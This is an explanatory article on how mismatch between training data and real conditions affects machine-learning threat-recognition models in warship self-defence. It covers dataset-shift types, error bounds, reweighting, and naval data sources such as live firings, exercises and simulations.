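# Training-data mismatch in machine learning for ship self-defence

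## How a warship defends itself and where machine learning is used

Ship self-defence is the last layer of a warship's protection. It consists of the sensors, weapons and procedures a crew uses to stop a missile, aircraft, drone or fast boat already heading for the ship. Most of it relies on radar, interceptor missiles, guns, decoys and rules that engineers and officers write by hand. Navies have begun to add machine learning, in which a program learns from examples how to sort what the sensors detect, instead of following written instructions. One such program, a threat-recognition model, sorts a ship's contacts (the objects its sensors detect) into classes such as missile, drone, airliner or fishing boat, or rates how threatening they are.

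Training examples come from trials, simulations, exercises and recordings, often made in places unlike the one where the ship will have to fight. Training-data mismatch is a difference between the data a model learned from and the inputs it receives in use, large enough to affect its errors. The harm an error does depends on which part of the defence uses the model and who acts on its output.

### From detection to assessment

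Whitely (2001), in *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development*, divides defence into three functions: detect, control and engage. SSDS is the Ship Self-Defense System, US Navy software that connects a ship's sensors to its weapons. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reports in *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS) Mk 2 Integrated Combat Systems* that the Mk 2 version is the core of the combat system on amphibious ships and aircraft carriers. Johnson, Green and colleagues, in *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, split the use of a weapon into 28 functions, but seven steps are enough to follow an engagement.

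The ship's sensors first detect an object. A radar sends out pulses and receives their echoes, an infrared sensor registers heat, and a radio receiver picks up the signals that some missiles emit as they home in. A crew can do little with a single echo, so the combat system links successive detections into a track, a running estimate of the object's position, speed and heading. SSDS combines measurements from all the sensors into composite tracks, so a radar and an infrared camera following the same missile produce one track instead of two.

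The next step is identification, where a threat-recognition model would mainly be used. The crew consider how high and fast the object is flying, whether it keeps to an air route and whether it answers an electronic identification query. Whitely illustrates this step with an invented night battle. An aircraft leaves the commercial traffic, and its label changes from "unknown, assumed friendly" to "unknown, assumed hostile". When two missiles separate from it, the label becomes "positive hostile".

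Real contacts can be hard to identify. In *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025), a former destroyer commander said that an unknown track at 10,000 feet, flying towards the carrier at 340 knots, would first suggest a friendly F-18 fighter. In the Red Sea, a hostile drone might appear at the same bearing and range, perhaps somewhat lower, and sailors or radar systems sometimes swapped the two tracks. "All these drones just act like airplanes," a serving officer said. Radar also picks up clutter, which is echoes from things that are not targets. The former commander described long streaks on the display that seemed to rush at the ship at 780 knots and then vanished, and worried that a crew used to dismissing them all day would eventually dismiss a missile.

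Once the crew have identified an object, or guessed its identity, they judge the threat by considering whether it is heading for the ship, how soon it will arrive and whether anything else is more urgent. They then check weapon range, nearby friendly aircraft and the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when they may fire) before assigning an interceptor missile, a gun, a jammer or a decoy. They fire, assess whether the shot worked and, if it did not, repeat the process. When several attackers are in the air, all of these steps run at once for different tracks. A team of 10 to 20 sailors in the combat information center, led by the tactical action officer, keeps the tracks distinct.

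Machines have been able to run the whole sequence for decades. The Phalanx radar-guided gun, which first went to sea in 1980, searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets and assesses the kill by itself, according to the US Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021). The Navy training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)* describes how SSDS can either recommend an engagement to its operators or, in automatic mode, fire, jam or launch decoys without waiting for them. Crews seldom use the automatic mode of their combat systems, according to Armada International's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence in a Naval Context*. They have good reason to keep it available, because they may have very little time to respond.

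### How little time there is

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the sea curves away beneath them, so a missile flying just above the waves stays hidden until it is close. Ordinary air bends the waves slightly downwards. Engineers allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is, about 8,500 km. From a height h, the horizon then lies at a distance of √(2 × radius × h), which comes to about 4.12√h kilometres when h is in metres. The antenna and the missile each have a horizon, and the radar can first detect the missile when the two meet:

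distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

For an antenna at 20 m and a missile at 5 m, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. A missile at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds.

The crew cannot spend all 92 seconds deciding, because the interceptor needs time to reach the missile. Suppose, for illustration, that the interceptor averages 700 m/s and the crew want to stop the missile 5 km from the ship. The missile reaches that point after about 75 seconds and the interceptor takes 7 seconds to get there, so they must launch within 68 seconds. If they want the first interception at 15 km, to leave time for a second try, they have only 21 seconds for tracking, identification, judgement and weapon assignment. A model that needs another ten seconds of data before its output settles would use about half of that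 time.

Faster missiles leave less time to respond. At twice the speed of sound, the missile in this example arrives in about 41 seconds. Defense Industry Daily's *SSDS* gives 45 seconds from first appearance to impact for a missile at Mach 3, three times the speed of sound. That corresponds to first detection at roughly 46 km, so it must assume a higher antenna or a higher-flying missile. The sea-skimming calculation does not apply to ballistic missiles, which come down from high altitude, but they are very fast. The commander of the destroyer USS Carney put the time for dealing with one at "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). Crews also do not always destroy a missile while it is far away. In January 2024 an anti-ship missile came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely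 before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it (Navy Times, 2024). A missile flying at 300 m/s covers a nautical mile in about six seconds.

### Hand-written rules and learned models

This kind of automation does not require machine learning. SSDS follows rules that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) calls identification and engagement "doctrine statements". For example, a rule might mark a contact as assumed hostile if it is closing fast, flying low and not answering the identification query. People write the rules, and the ship's operators set the numbers in them to suit the circumstances. In Whitely's fictional battle, the officers had entered their doctrine earlier in the evening, based on what they knew about the threat and nearby friendly ships.

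A learned model starts from labelled examples, such as a radar track labelled "drone" or an infrared image labelled "fishing boat". The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs each example through the formula, compares the output with the label and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A common measure of error is the negative logarithm of the score that the model gave to the correct label. The error is about 0.1 when that score is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1, so confident mistakes count heavily. After many thousands of adjustments, the formula fits the examples well, and engineers then test it on examples they held back from training.

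A learned model is trained on examples of missiles instead of being given a written definition of one. This is useful because no officer could write down which patterns of pixels make up a fishing boat in a swell, but it also makes the model's flaws harder to find. An officer can read a rule and notice that a slow drone will never trigger it, but cannot read a model's parameters in the same way. If most of the missile examples came from clear days on a test range, the model may partly rely on a clear sky to identify a missile, and testing it on more data from the same range would not reveal this.

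Rules also have blind spots, because the people who write them can only provide for situations they thought of. A rule with badly chosen numbers will give wrong results, just as a neural network can. A reviewer can learn much about how a rule will behave by reading it, but reviewing a learned model requires studying its training examples and testing it on inputs unlike them.

### Classes, scores and thresholds

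Threat-recognition models are usually classifiers, which have a fixed list of classes. For each contact, a classifier produces a confidence score for every class, and in the common design the scores add up to one. A contact might receive 0.70 for missile, 0.20 for drone, 0.09 for airliner and 0.01 for fishing boat. With this design, an object that belongs to none of the four classes still receives scores that add up to one, all for wrong classes.

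Somebody then has to choose a threshold, the score at which the system raises an alert. A real threat that scores below the threshold is a miss, and a harmless contact that scores above it is a false alarm. In an imaginary test with 20 missiles and 1,000 harmless contacts, the model might catch 18 missiles and raise 30 false alarms at a threshold of 0.5, but catch 14 missiles and raise 5 false alarms at 0.9. Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other without changing the model.

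There is a standard way to set it. If p is the probability that the contact is a missile, staying silent carries an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss, and an alert carries an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. The alert is worth raising when the first is larger, which happens once p exceeds

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for the missile score should be 0.1. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its scores are accurate probabilities, so one in ten contacts with a score of 0.1 is a missile. Engineers check calibration on the data they have. In other waters, with other traffic, one in three contacts with that score might be a missile, or one in a thousand, and the threshold would then be wrong.

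Other sensors, a rule and several people may come between the model's score and the decision to fire. They may keep a false alarm from becoming a false engagement (firing on something that was not a threat) or a miss from becoming a missed engagement (failing to fire on a real threat in time). How much they can correct depends on the system, and the systems that navies have described publicly differ a good deal.

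### What navies have put aboard

The clearest public case of AI being used against missiles at sea is a British trial in May 2021. The destroyer HMS Dragon and the frigate HMS Lancaster tested two AI applications, Startle and Sycoiea, during Formidable Shield, a NATO live-fire exercise off Scotland and Norway. An officer aboard Lancaster said nobody had tested AI against live missiles before, according to the Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021).

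Startle, made by the British firm Roke, gives recommendations and alerts to the sailors who monitor the air picture, the display of everything flying nearby. ITPro's *AI will help Royal Navy warships detect combat threats*, written before the trial, describes software modelled on the brain's conditioned fear response, which learns to detect threats from those it has already encountered. It first picks out possible threats, then redistributes its computing resources to check whether they are real. Sycoiea, made by the technology company CGI, handles the later steps. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time* says it works by "identifying the nearest threat and how best to deal with it", and Janes' *RN evaluates AI decision aids as part of ‘ASD/FS-21'* adds that it does this for a whole force as well as for one ship.

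Both systems advise, and the official accounts give neither of them authority to fire. The Royal Navy and the UK government announced an experiment rather than a system in regular service. A sailor aboard Lancaster reported identifying missile threats more quickly than usual, but it is hard to say how well the systems worked because the announcements gave no count of misses or false alarms and did not describe the training data. They also did not explain how much of Sycoiea is learned. Programmers can also solve weapon assignment with hand-written optimisation, and the label "AI" covers both approaches.

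A French Navy specialist told Armada International in about 2022 that the navy also uses AI to process information for its operators and reduce their workload. The specialist did not name a system or a task in missile defence.

The most concrete American purchase came in October 2026, when the US Navy gave Applied Intuition a production contract to put its Intelligent Perception System on five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers, according to Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026). The system uses images from shipboard cameras and infrared sensors to detect, track and classify vessels in real time. On the bridge, it draws overlays on the picture and raises an alert when a vessel is on a potentially dangerous course. In the combat information center, it displays the vessels, their classes and their predicted movements. It also keeps machine-readable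 records of surface contacts, which sailors have until now logged on paper. The company can update its models over the air and trains them partly on recordings from an earlier collection kit, which DefenseScoop's *Navy program turns ships into continuous data pipelines for AI development* (2026) describes.

This system also advises, and the Navy bought it to recognise vessels, not missiles. It is therefore not evidence that American destroyers now rely on machine learning to identify incoming weapons. It is still relevant to self-defence because a fast boat can be an attacker, and the people who would decide whether to fire on it see the same display. The computers and data links aboard could also support other detection models later, which is part of what the company is selling.

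Learned recognition is also spreading to small uncrewed boats. *MARTAC USVs Gain Real-Time Machine Vision from SEA.AI* (Naval News, 2026) reports that the boat builder MARTAC has added machine vision that classifies contacts at the sensor, without anyone watching the video. Of the systems described here, one from BAE Systems comes closest to acting on its own. *BAE Systems tests autonomous weapon control on retrofitted fast boat* (Bahtic, 2026) reported in November that the system identified a simulated threat vessel and chased it on its own in a demonstration. In a separate live-firing scenario, a human operator identified the target as a threat and authorised the engagement before the system controlled the gun.

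The US Navy has also tried AI-powered sonar against submarines, at this summer's Rim of the Pacific exercise, according to *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026). *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, asked companies for AI that could turn scattered sensor data into a current picture of space and missile threats, because existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects". That request was not for a shipboard system. None of these American announcements describes a learned model that identifies incoming missiles aboard a warship in service, though classified programmes may well exist.

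A model's errors can do harm even when a person is in charge. In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, Babick asks whether sailors will trust such a tool enough to use it and still think for themselves. With 21 seconds to work in, a tactical action officer has little chance to examine a confident wrong label, which may be the officer's main source of information.

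## The ways training data can differ from what a ship meets

A model that passed every test on data like its training examples can still give a confident wrong label, and war makes this more likely. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, argued that military autonomous systems need incoming data that align with the data used to develop and test them, and that harsh, changing and hostile surroundings often prevent this. Nobody can foresee every failure that results, but statisticians have sorted the underlying differences into a few kinds. Knowing which kind a ship faces matters because a remedy for one can be useless against another.

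### Splitting the joint distribution

Let x stand for everything a model receives about one contact, such as a radar track or an infrared image, and let y stand for the correct label. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination, for example a slow, low track that belongs to a drone. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define dataset shift, also known as distribution shift, as any case in which

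P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

Two real datasets never match exactly, so the difference amounts to training-data mismatch only when it is large enough to affect the model's errors.

Probability theory allows two equivalent ways of splitting the joint distribution:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) × P(x)

P(x, y) = P(x | y) × P(y)

P(x) describes how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) is the probability of a label given the input. P(y) is each class's share of the contacts, and P(x | y) describes what members of a class look like to the sensors. The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors change and which stay fixed.

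**Covariate shift** is a change in P(x), the distribution of the input variables (covariates), while P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose all the training recordings of a certain missile come from clear days, and a ship meets that missile in heavy rain. The echoes are weaker and noisier, so inputs that were rare in training become common, but the correct label for them is still "missile".

A change in the inputs can do harm even when the rule linking them to labels stays the same. Piratla (2023), in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, attributes this to incidental features that accompanied a class in training but no longer predict it elsewhere. A clear sky might be such a feature for missiles. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, point out that the model may also have learned the rule badly wherever it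 had few examples. Those errors hardly matter until such inputs become common.

The rain case is no longer only covariate shift if the rain is so heavy that the missile's echo looks exactly like clutter. An input that nearly always meant clutter in training then sometimes means a missile, so P(y | x) has changed as well. Even an ideal model would make mistakes, because its input lacks the information needed to tell a missile from clutter.

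**Label shift** is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. For example, suppose 20% of contacts in a training set are drones and 80% are aircraft, and 80% of the drones but only 10% of the aircraft fly slowly. Of every 100 contacts, 16 are slow drones and 8 are slow aircraft, so a slow contact is a drone with probability 16/24, or 0.67. If an enemy then launches enough drones to make up half of all contacts, 40 in every 100 are slow drones and 5 are slow aircraft, and the probability rises to 40/45, or 0.89. The probability that a fast contact is a drone rises from 0.05 to 0.18. A model calibrated on the old data will still give 0.67 and 0.05, so a threshold chosen for those scores will miss more drones than the crew expect.

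An engineer who knows the new proportions can correct this without retraining by multiplying each class's score by P_use(y)/P_train(y) and rescaling the scores to add up to one. The proportions are harder to get, but González and colleagues describe a 2002 method by Saerens and others that estimates them from unlabelled contacts. It alternates between adjusting the scores and re-estimating the proportions until the two are consistent.

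The correction assumes that drones still look the way they did in the training data. If all the additional drones are a jet-powered type that made up a small part of the training examples, the typical drone has changed too. González and colleagues call this local covariate shift and give the example of plankton surveys, where a rise in one broad class often comes from a single species within it. If each species had its own label, the change would be ordinary label shift. Labelling drones by type would likewise make a rise in jet-powered drones a label shift, which the correction can handle.

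**Concept shift** occurs when the correct label for the same input changes. An aircraft that leaves its air route and descends towards a warship without answering calls is usually a patrol or a navigation error in peacetime, but the same track may be an attack in wartime. The effect on a model depends on what its labels describe. An airliner is still an airliner after war breaks out, so a model that only sorts contacts by type can remain correct, but one that rates their threat cannot. Concept shift also occurs when the boundary of a class moves, for example when a commander lowers the standard for calling a contact hostile and some labels in the old training set become wrong. Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider concept shift the hardest of the three kinds.

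### Cases that fit two kinds at once

The categories overlap. Suppose every drone flies at 50 to 80 m/s and every missile at 250 to 350 m/s, and the share of drones rises. The distribution of speeds within each class stays the same, so this is label shift. Slow contacts become more common, but anything flying at 60 m/s is still certainly a drone. P(x) has therefore changed while P(y | x) has not, which also meets the definition of covariate shift. González and colleagues discuss an example of this form and remove the ambiguity by reserving "covariate shift" for cases in which P(x | y) changes too.

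When different classes produce similar sensor readings, label shift resembles concept shift. The former destroyer commander's ambiguous track was once probably a friendly F-18, but in the Red Sea it might be a drone. The arrival of drones changed the proportions of the classes, which changed the best label for the same track.

A crew may be unable to tell which kind of mismatch they face, because the true identity of many contacts is never confirmed. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift.

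The estimated share of drones depends on whether the crew assume label shift or covariate shift. In the example with slow and fast contacts, suppose they know only that the share of slow contacts has risen from 24% to 45%. If they assume label shift, drones must make up half of the contacts. If they assume covariate shift, a slow contact is still a drone with probability 0.67 and a fast one with probability 0.05, so drones make up about 33% of contacts.

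*Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) warns that the two assumptions tend to give noticeably different estimates, and recommends assuming label shift where the class causes the features. A missile causes its echo, so this advice favours label shift for radar. Label shift is only a starting point, though, because rain changes the echo from a given missile and so breaks the assumption.

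### An object with no label

An uncrewed boat loaded with explosives belongs to an unseen class if the ship's model was trained only to recognise missiles, aerial drones, airliners and fishing boats. The three kinds of shift do not capture this case, because they describe changes among labels the model already has. Every label the model can give the boat is wrong, however clear the picture. Correcting for label shift does not help, because the correction would divide by the boat's share of the training data, which is zero, and the model has no score for the boat to correct.

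Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, call such inputs novelty. They advise designers not to rely on getting a better estimate after detecting novelty, whereas a backup sensor or noise removal may provide one when fog has spoiled an image. They separate novelty from unfamiliar members of a known class, such as people in winter coats when a pedestrian detector was trained on summer images. If the model had a class for small attack craft, the drone boat would be an unfamiliar member of that class rather than novelty, and a correct answer would at least be possible.

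| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Ship example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), how often each input occurs | P(y \| x), the right label for an input | A known missile in heavy rain |
| Label shift | P(y), the share of each class | P(x \| y), what each class looks like | A rising share of drones |
| Concept shift | P(y \| x), the right label for an input | The input itself | A flight profile that is routine in peace and hostile in war |
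| Unseen class | The set of objects present | The model's list of labels | A drone boat with no label |

Authors use these names differently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found the general problem under names such as "changing environments" and "fracture points". They also found one definition of covariate shift that requires P(y | x) to change, whereas the usual definition requires it to stay the same. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* records that label shift is also called "prior probability shift", "target shift" or "global drift". In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) count the arrival of a new class as label shift.

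Authors use different terms even for the shift caused by unexpected rain. Hodge and colleagues list it as a cause of covariate shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use that term only where the inputs determine the class, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Where the class produces the inputs, as a missile produces an echo, they would use "concept shift" for a change in P(x | y), such as the one rain causes. A claim that a model is "robust to covariate shift" is therefore hard to interpret unless its author defines the term.

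### How large the error can become

A result by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, limits how much worse a model can do in new surroundings. It applies to models with two classes, such as threat and non-threat. For a model h,

error in use ≤ training-domain error + ½ × distance between domains + λ

The training-domain error is the model's error rate on the kind of data it learned from, which engineers can estimate with held-back examples.

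The distance depends only on the inputs. Any two models from the same family as h disagree at some rate on training inputs and at some rate on inputs from use. The distance is twice the largest gap between these two rates across all such pairs. Differences between the inputs that could not change the output of any model in the family do not affect the distance.

The last term, λ, is the summed error of the best joint model, which is the model in the family with the lowest sum of errors in the two domains. It is small when a single model could do well in both.

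The bound comes from adding three inequalities. First, the error of h in use is at most the best joint model's error in use plus the rate at which the two models disagree there. Second, that disagreement rate exceeds the rate on training inputs by at most half the distance. Third, the disagreement rate on training inputs is at most the sum of the two models' errors on those inputs. With a training-domain error of 2%, a half-distance of 0.10 and a λ of 3%, the error in use is at most 15%, though it may be far lower.

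Engineers can estimate the distance without labels by training a second classifier to tell training inputs from inputs recorded aboard. The estimated distance is 0 if this classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it separates them perfectly. At a distance of 2, the half-distance is 1, so the bound allows an error of 100% and is useless. The full theorem adds a term for the uncertainty of this estimate, which shrinks as the samples grow. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) shows that a more flexible classifier can give a large distance where a simple one gives almost none. A large neural network could probably separate recordings from two cameras by harmless differences in their noise, so the bound may be of little use for the networks a navy would use.

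The λ term is harder to estimate because it requires correct labels from the place of use, but concept shift shows why it cannot be left out. Suppose 10% of contacts fly a profile that is always harmless in peace and always hostile in war, and nothing else differs between the two settings. A perfect peacetime model has a training-domain error of 0 but is wrong about 10% of contacts in war. The distance is also 0 because the inputs are the same, so comparing inputs alone would not reveal the problem. Any model must get this profile wrong in one of the two settings, so λ is 10% and accounts for the whole wartime error.

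The bound also covers only the average error, which can be tiny even for a model that misses every missile, if missiles are rare. New methods still build on the bound. *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025), for example, extends it to models that first predict intermediate concepts and then a label.

Ben-David and colleagues also asked how to combine plentiful old data with a few labelled examples from the new domain. The best mixture depends on the amount of each and on A, which combines the half-distance, its uncertainty and λ. In Redko and colleagues' restatement, old data stop being useful once the number of new labelled examples reaches roughly the complexity of the model family divided by A². With an illustrative complexity of 100 and an A of 0.1, that threshold is 10,000 examples, so a navy with a few hundred labelled contacts from a new theatre should keep training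 on its trial data too.

### Why reweighting cannot fill a gap

A common remedy for covariate shift is importance weighting, which makes training examples count more if they resemble what the ship will meet. Each example receives the weight

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

Averaging the weighted errors over the training data then gives the error in use, because p_train(x) × w(x) equals p_use(x). Suppose 90% of the training images show clear weather and 10% show rain, while the ship will meet each half the time. Clear images get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and rainy ones get 0.5/0.1, or 5. If the model errs on 2% of clear images and 20% of rainy ones, its unweighted average error is 3.8%. Its weighted average error is 11%, which is the rate to expect on the ship.

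If the rainy images are removed from the training set, the clear ones get a weight of 0.5, and the weighted average error is 0.5 × 2%, or 1%. The estimate stays at 1% whether the model errs on 20% of rainy images, which makes the true error 11%, or on all of them, which makes it 51%. For rain, the formula divides by zero, and there are no training examples to weight. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives a medical parallel: no reweighting can make a dataset that contains only men represent the general population.

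Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, proved that the weighted average of the training loss always underestimates the loss in use when use includes cases that the training data lack. They also showed that the model's success in such cases depends on luck. They trained a model on points from two squares, a red one above a blue one, and tested it on those squares and two more to their right. When the new squares repeated the pattern, the weighted model did well. When the new squares had the colours reversed, its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The training points came from the same two squares both times, so nobody could have used them to predict which pattern the new squares would have.

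Their method separates the missing region from the rest and trains directly on a few labelled examples from it. It outperformed ordinary weighting on standard image sets, including a test on handwritten digits with as few as two examples per digit. This could help a navy that can record a little data in rain, but it cannot help with a weapon that nobody has recorded. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) reduces the need for individual labels but also uses a small amount of data from the new conditions.

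A very small overlap also causes problems. *Mandoline* (2021) describes how a handful of examples can receive enormous weights and reduce the effective sample size. With 990 clear images and 10 rainy ones, and the same even split between clear and rainy conditions in use, each rainy image gets a weight of 50. The effective sample size is then about 40 images instead of 1,000, by the standard formula (the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares). One mislabelled rainy image could noticeably distort the result.

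*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) reports that weights can lose their effect on large networks that fit all their training examples, if training uses the usual logarithmic measure of error. Once the error on every example is close to zero, multiplying some of the errors by five changes little. A different measure of error restored the effect in the paper's experiments.

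### Problems that look like mismatch

**Overfitting** means that a model has learned accidental details of its training examples, so it does badly on new examples even when they come from the same source. An error of 1% on the training examples and 15% on held-back examples from the same trials points to overfitting. Errors of 2% and 3% on those sets, followed by 20% at sea, point to mismatch. More data of the same kind usually reduces overfitting but may do nothing about mismatch. A model can also fail to learn something its data cover well, which Hodge and colleagues treat separately from gaps in the data.

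Sensor faults can cause mismatch, but it also arises when every sensor works, for instance when a ship carries a different radar from the one used in trials. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. A failing camera makes the images grainier but does not change how far the aircraft tends to stray from the centreline, whereas a new airport changes both the images and the straying. The remedy for the failing camera is to replace it, and the remedy for the new airport is to collect data and retrain. Aboard ship, a failing receiver would similarly alter the echoes without altering the mix of traffic, and retraining the model to suit it would be a mistake.

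**Data poisoning** is deliberate tampering with training data to make a model learn something false. It makes the training data differ from what the ship meets, even if the ship's surroundings are ordinary. Collecting more varied data will not remove the altered examples. Investigators need the data's provenance, the record of where they came from and who has changed them. Poisoning differs from an adversarial input, which Ferreira and colleagues define as an intentional change to the data a finished model receives.

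**Gradual drift** is a shift that builds up slowly, as when drones become more common over a year. Any of the shifts can develop this way or appear within an hour, as when a ship sails into a storm. González and colleagues note that many authors use "shift" and "drift" interchangeably. The distinction is useful because a navy has time to collect new recordings and retrain during slow drift, but after a sudden change the crew must use the model they already have.

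## Where naval training data come from and what each source leaves out

A model's training examples can only be as varied as the data its developers can obtain, and data about attacks on warships are scarce. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describes three situations: the data exist and are ready to use, a sensor produces them but nobody saves them, or there are none until somebody runs a simulation or stages an exercise. Developers therefore combine live firings, exercises, simulations, routine recordings, combat recordings and data that others collected for other purposes. Situations are selected and labelled differently in each source, and a model can learn the quirks of that process along with the features of the threat.

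### Live firings and staged exercises

In a live firing, a ship tracks and shoots at an incoming surrogate target, a drone or missile that imitates an enemy weapon. Navies hold these firings mainly to test weapons and combat systems, so training data are a by-product. The labels are very reliable because the planners know what the target was and where it flew. But the planners choose the day, the flight path and the number of targets, and they keep civilian ships and aircraft away for safety. The recordings therefore contain few of the airliners and fishing boats that a model must distinguish from missiles. The surrogate may also match the enemy weapon in speed and height but not in heat or radar echo.

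The number of measurements in these recordings can overstate how varied they are. Suppose a navy records 20 approaches, each for 90 seconds at 10 measurements a second. It then has 18,000 labelled measurements, but from only 20 flights, perhaps on four or five days and with two or three types of target. If it stayed dry on those days, none of the measurements shows a missile in rain.

Arranging more flights is slow. The US Navy uses the Self Defense Test Ship, a retired destroyer that can operate by remote control, for some of its riskiest firings. The ship spent 14 months in refit and returned to its home port in June 2025, according to NIWC Pacific, a Navy engineering centre.

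Exercises without live weapons allow more variety. In October 2023 the Royal Navy spent five days acting out small-boat operations on the Solent, the strait between the Isle of Wight and the English mainland. The Maritime Executive's *Royal Navy Trains AI to Detect Hostile Small Craft* (2023) reports that the exercise involved 13 vessels, 130 people, drones, a small aircraft and more than 50 cameras and sensors over an 18-mile course. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the British defence ministry's research body, wanted data for a model that distinguishes groups of boats moving at random, as pleasure craft do, from groups whose coordinated movement suggests an attack.

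The crews performed close formations, attack runs, convoys and beach landings. They also imitated the ragged movements of a poorly trained force, which makes a model trained on the data less likely to recognise only well-drilled attackers. The organisers recorded the weather, sea state and sensor positions along with the video, infrared, sonar and radar data, so developers can check which conditions the data include.

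A script makes labelling easy, because the organisers know what each crew was trying to do. But the "hostile" boats behave as friendly crews imagine an enemy would. The Maritime Executive mentions no recordings of real pleasure craft. If the developers take their harmless examples from elsewhere, a model could score well by recognising the Solent, the cameras or the navy's types of boat, and learn little about how attackers move. Rough weather may also be scarce in the data, since 40-knot winds hampered the trial on two of the five days.

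### Simulation and the 96% drone-swarm adviser

Simulation removes many of these limits. An engineer can surround a virtual ship with any number of weapons, in any weather, without endangering anybody. The program records what every object is, so nobody has to label the data by hand. A simulation can include a weapon that no friendly navy has recorded, if somebody can estimate how it looks and moves. The engineer can also change one condition while keeping everything else the same, which is almost impossible at sea. But every example depends on the simulator's assumptions, which the model also learns.

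In *Simulated Laser Weapon System Decision Support to Combat Drone Swarms*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Edwards (2021) trained a machine-learning model to advise a ship that defends itself with a laser. The model receives the number of drones of each type, as if the crew already knew this, and does not identify the drones itself. It predicts whether the ship will survive under one of two tactics, in which the laser either shoots the nearest drone first or ignores drones that cannot damage the ship.

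All the data came from Swarm Commander Tactics, a program that began as a tactics game for students. A spreadsheet randomly selected the drones and the tactic, the game simulated the battle, and the label recorded whether the ship survived.

Edwards reported an accuracy of 96%, but apparently measured it on the same battles used to train the model. The final version trained on 420 battles, including all those used in earlier rounds, and the 96% comes from 404 correct predictions out of 420. Earlier versions were tested on new battles. The first, trained on 273 battles, correctly predicted 60 of 69 new ones, or 87%. Edwards added those results to the training data, retrained the model and tested it on another 69 battles, and it again got 60 right. Accuracy on new battles is therefore closer to 87%, and with only 69 battles in a round, the usual statistical margin runs from about 77% to 93%.

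The 87% is less impressive given that the ship survived 206 of the first 273 battles, so a program that always predicted survival would have been right about 75% of the time on those. The model also made more of the more dangerous kind of error, wrongly predicting survival once in the first round of new battles and eight times in the second. Although all the battles came from a single game and involved no real sensors, Edwards found that some in the second round lay outside the range of the training data, which had included attacks by a single type of drone that the ship beat easily.

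The thesis shows that a student can produce hundreds of labelled battles when real ones are unavailable, but its results don't establish how well the adviser would perform at sea. Edwards describes the simulated ship and laser as simplified and unlike real systems, and a real crew would have to rely on error-prone sensors to identify and count the drones.

### From synthetic images to real sensors

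Researchers can directly measure how well a model trained on synthetic sensor images handles real ones. Much of the public work on radar uses army vehicles seen from aircraft, because researchers share a collection of real images of them, MSTAR. These images come from synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes received by a moving antenna into a picture.

A vehicle's radar image changes with the viewing angle, the radar, the ground and even the position of a turret or door. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* that measuring every combination is infeasible, so simulators are the only workable way to cover them. Their simulator, Salsa, traces rays as they bounce between a 3D model and the ground. It produced 21,600 images of ten vehicle types in under ten minutes on one graphics card.

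The researchers downloaded one 3D model of each vehicle type from the internet and gave it generic materials, without trying to match the vehicles in the test images. During training they randomly varied the resolution, background clutter, sensor noise and position of the vehicle, and added small disturbances calculated to make the classifier fail. The resulting system averaged the outputs of five networks and identified 86% of the real images correctly, which is a good result for a system trained on no real images.

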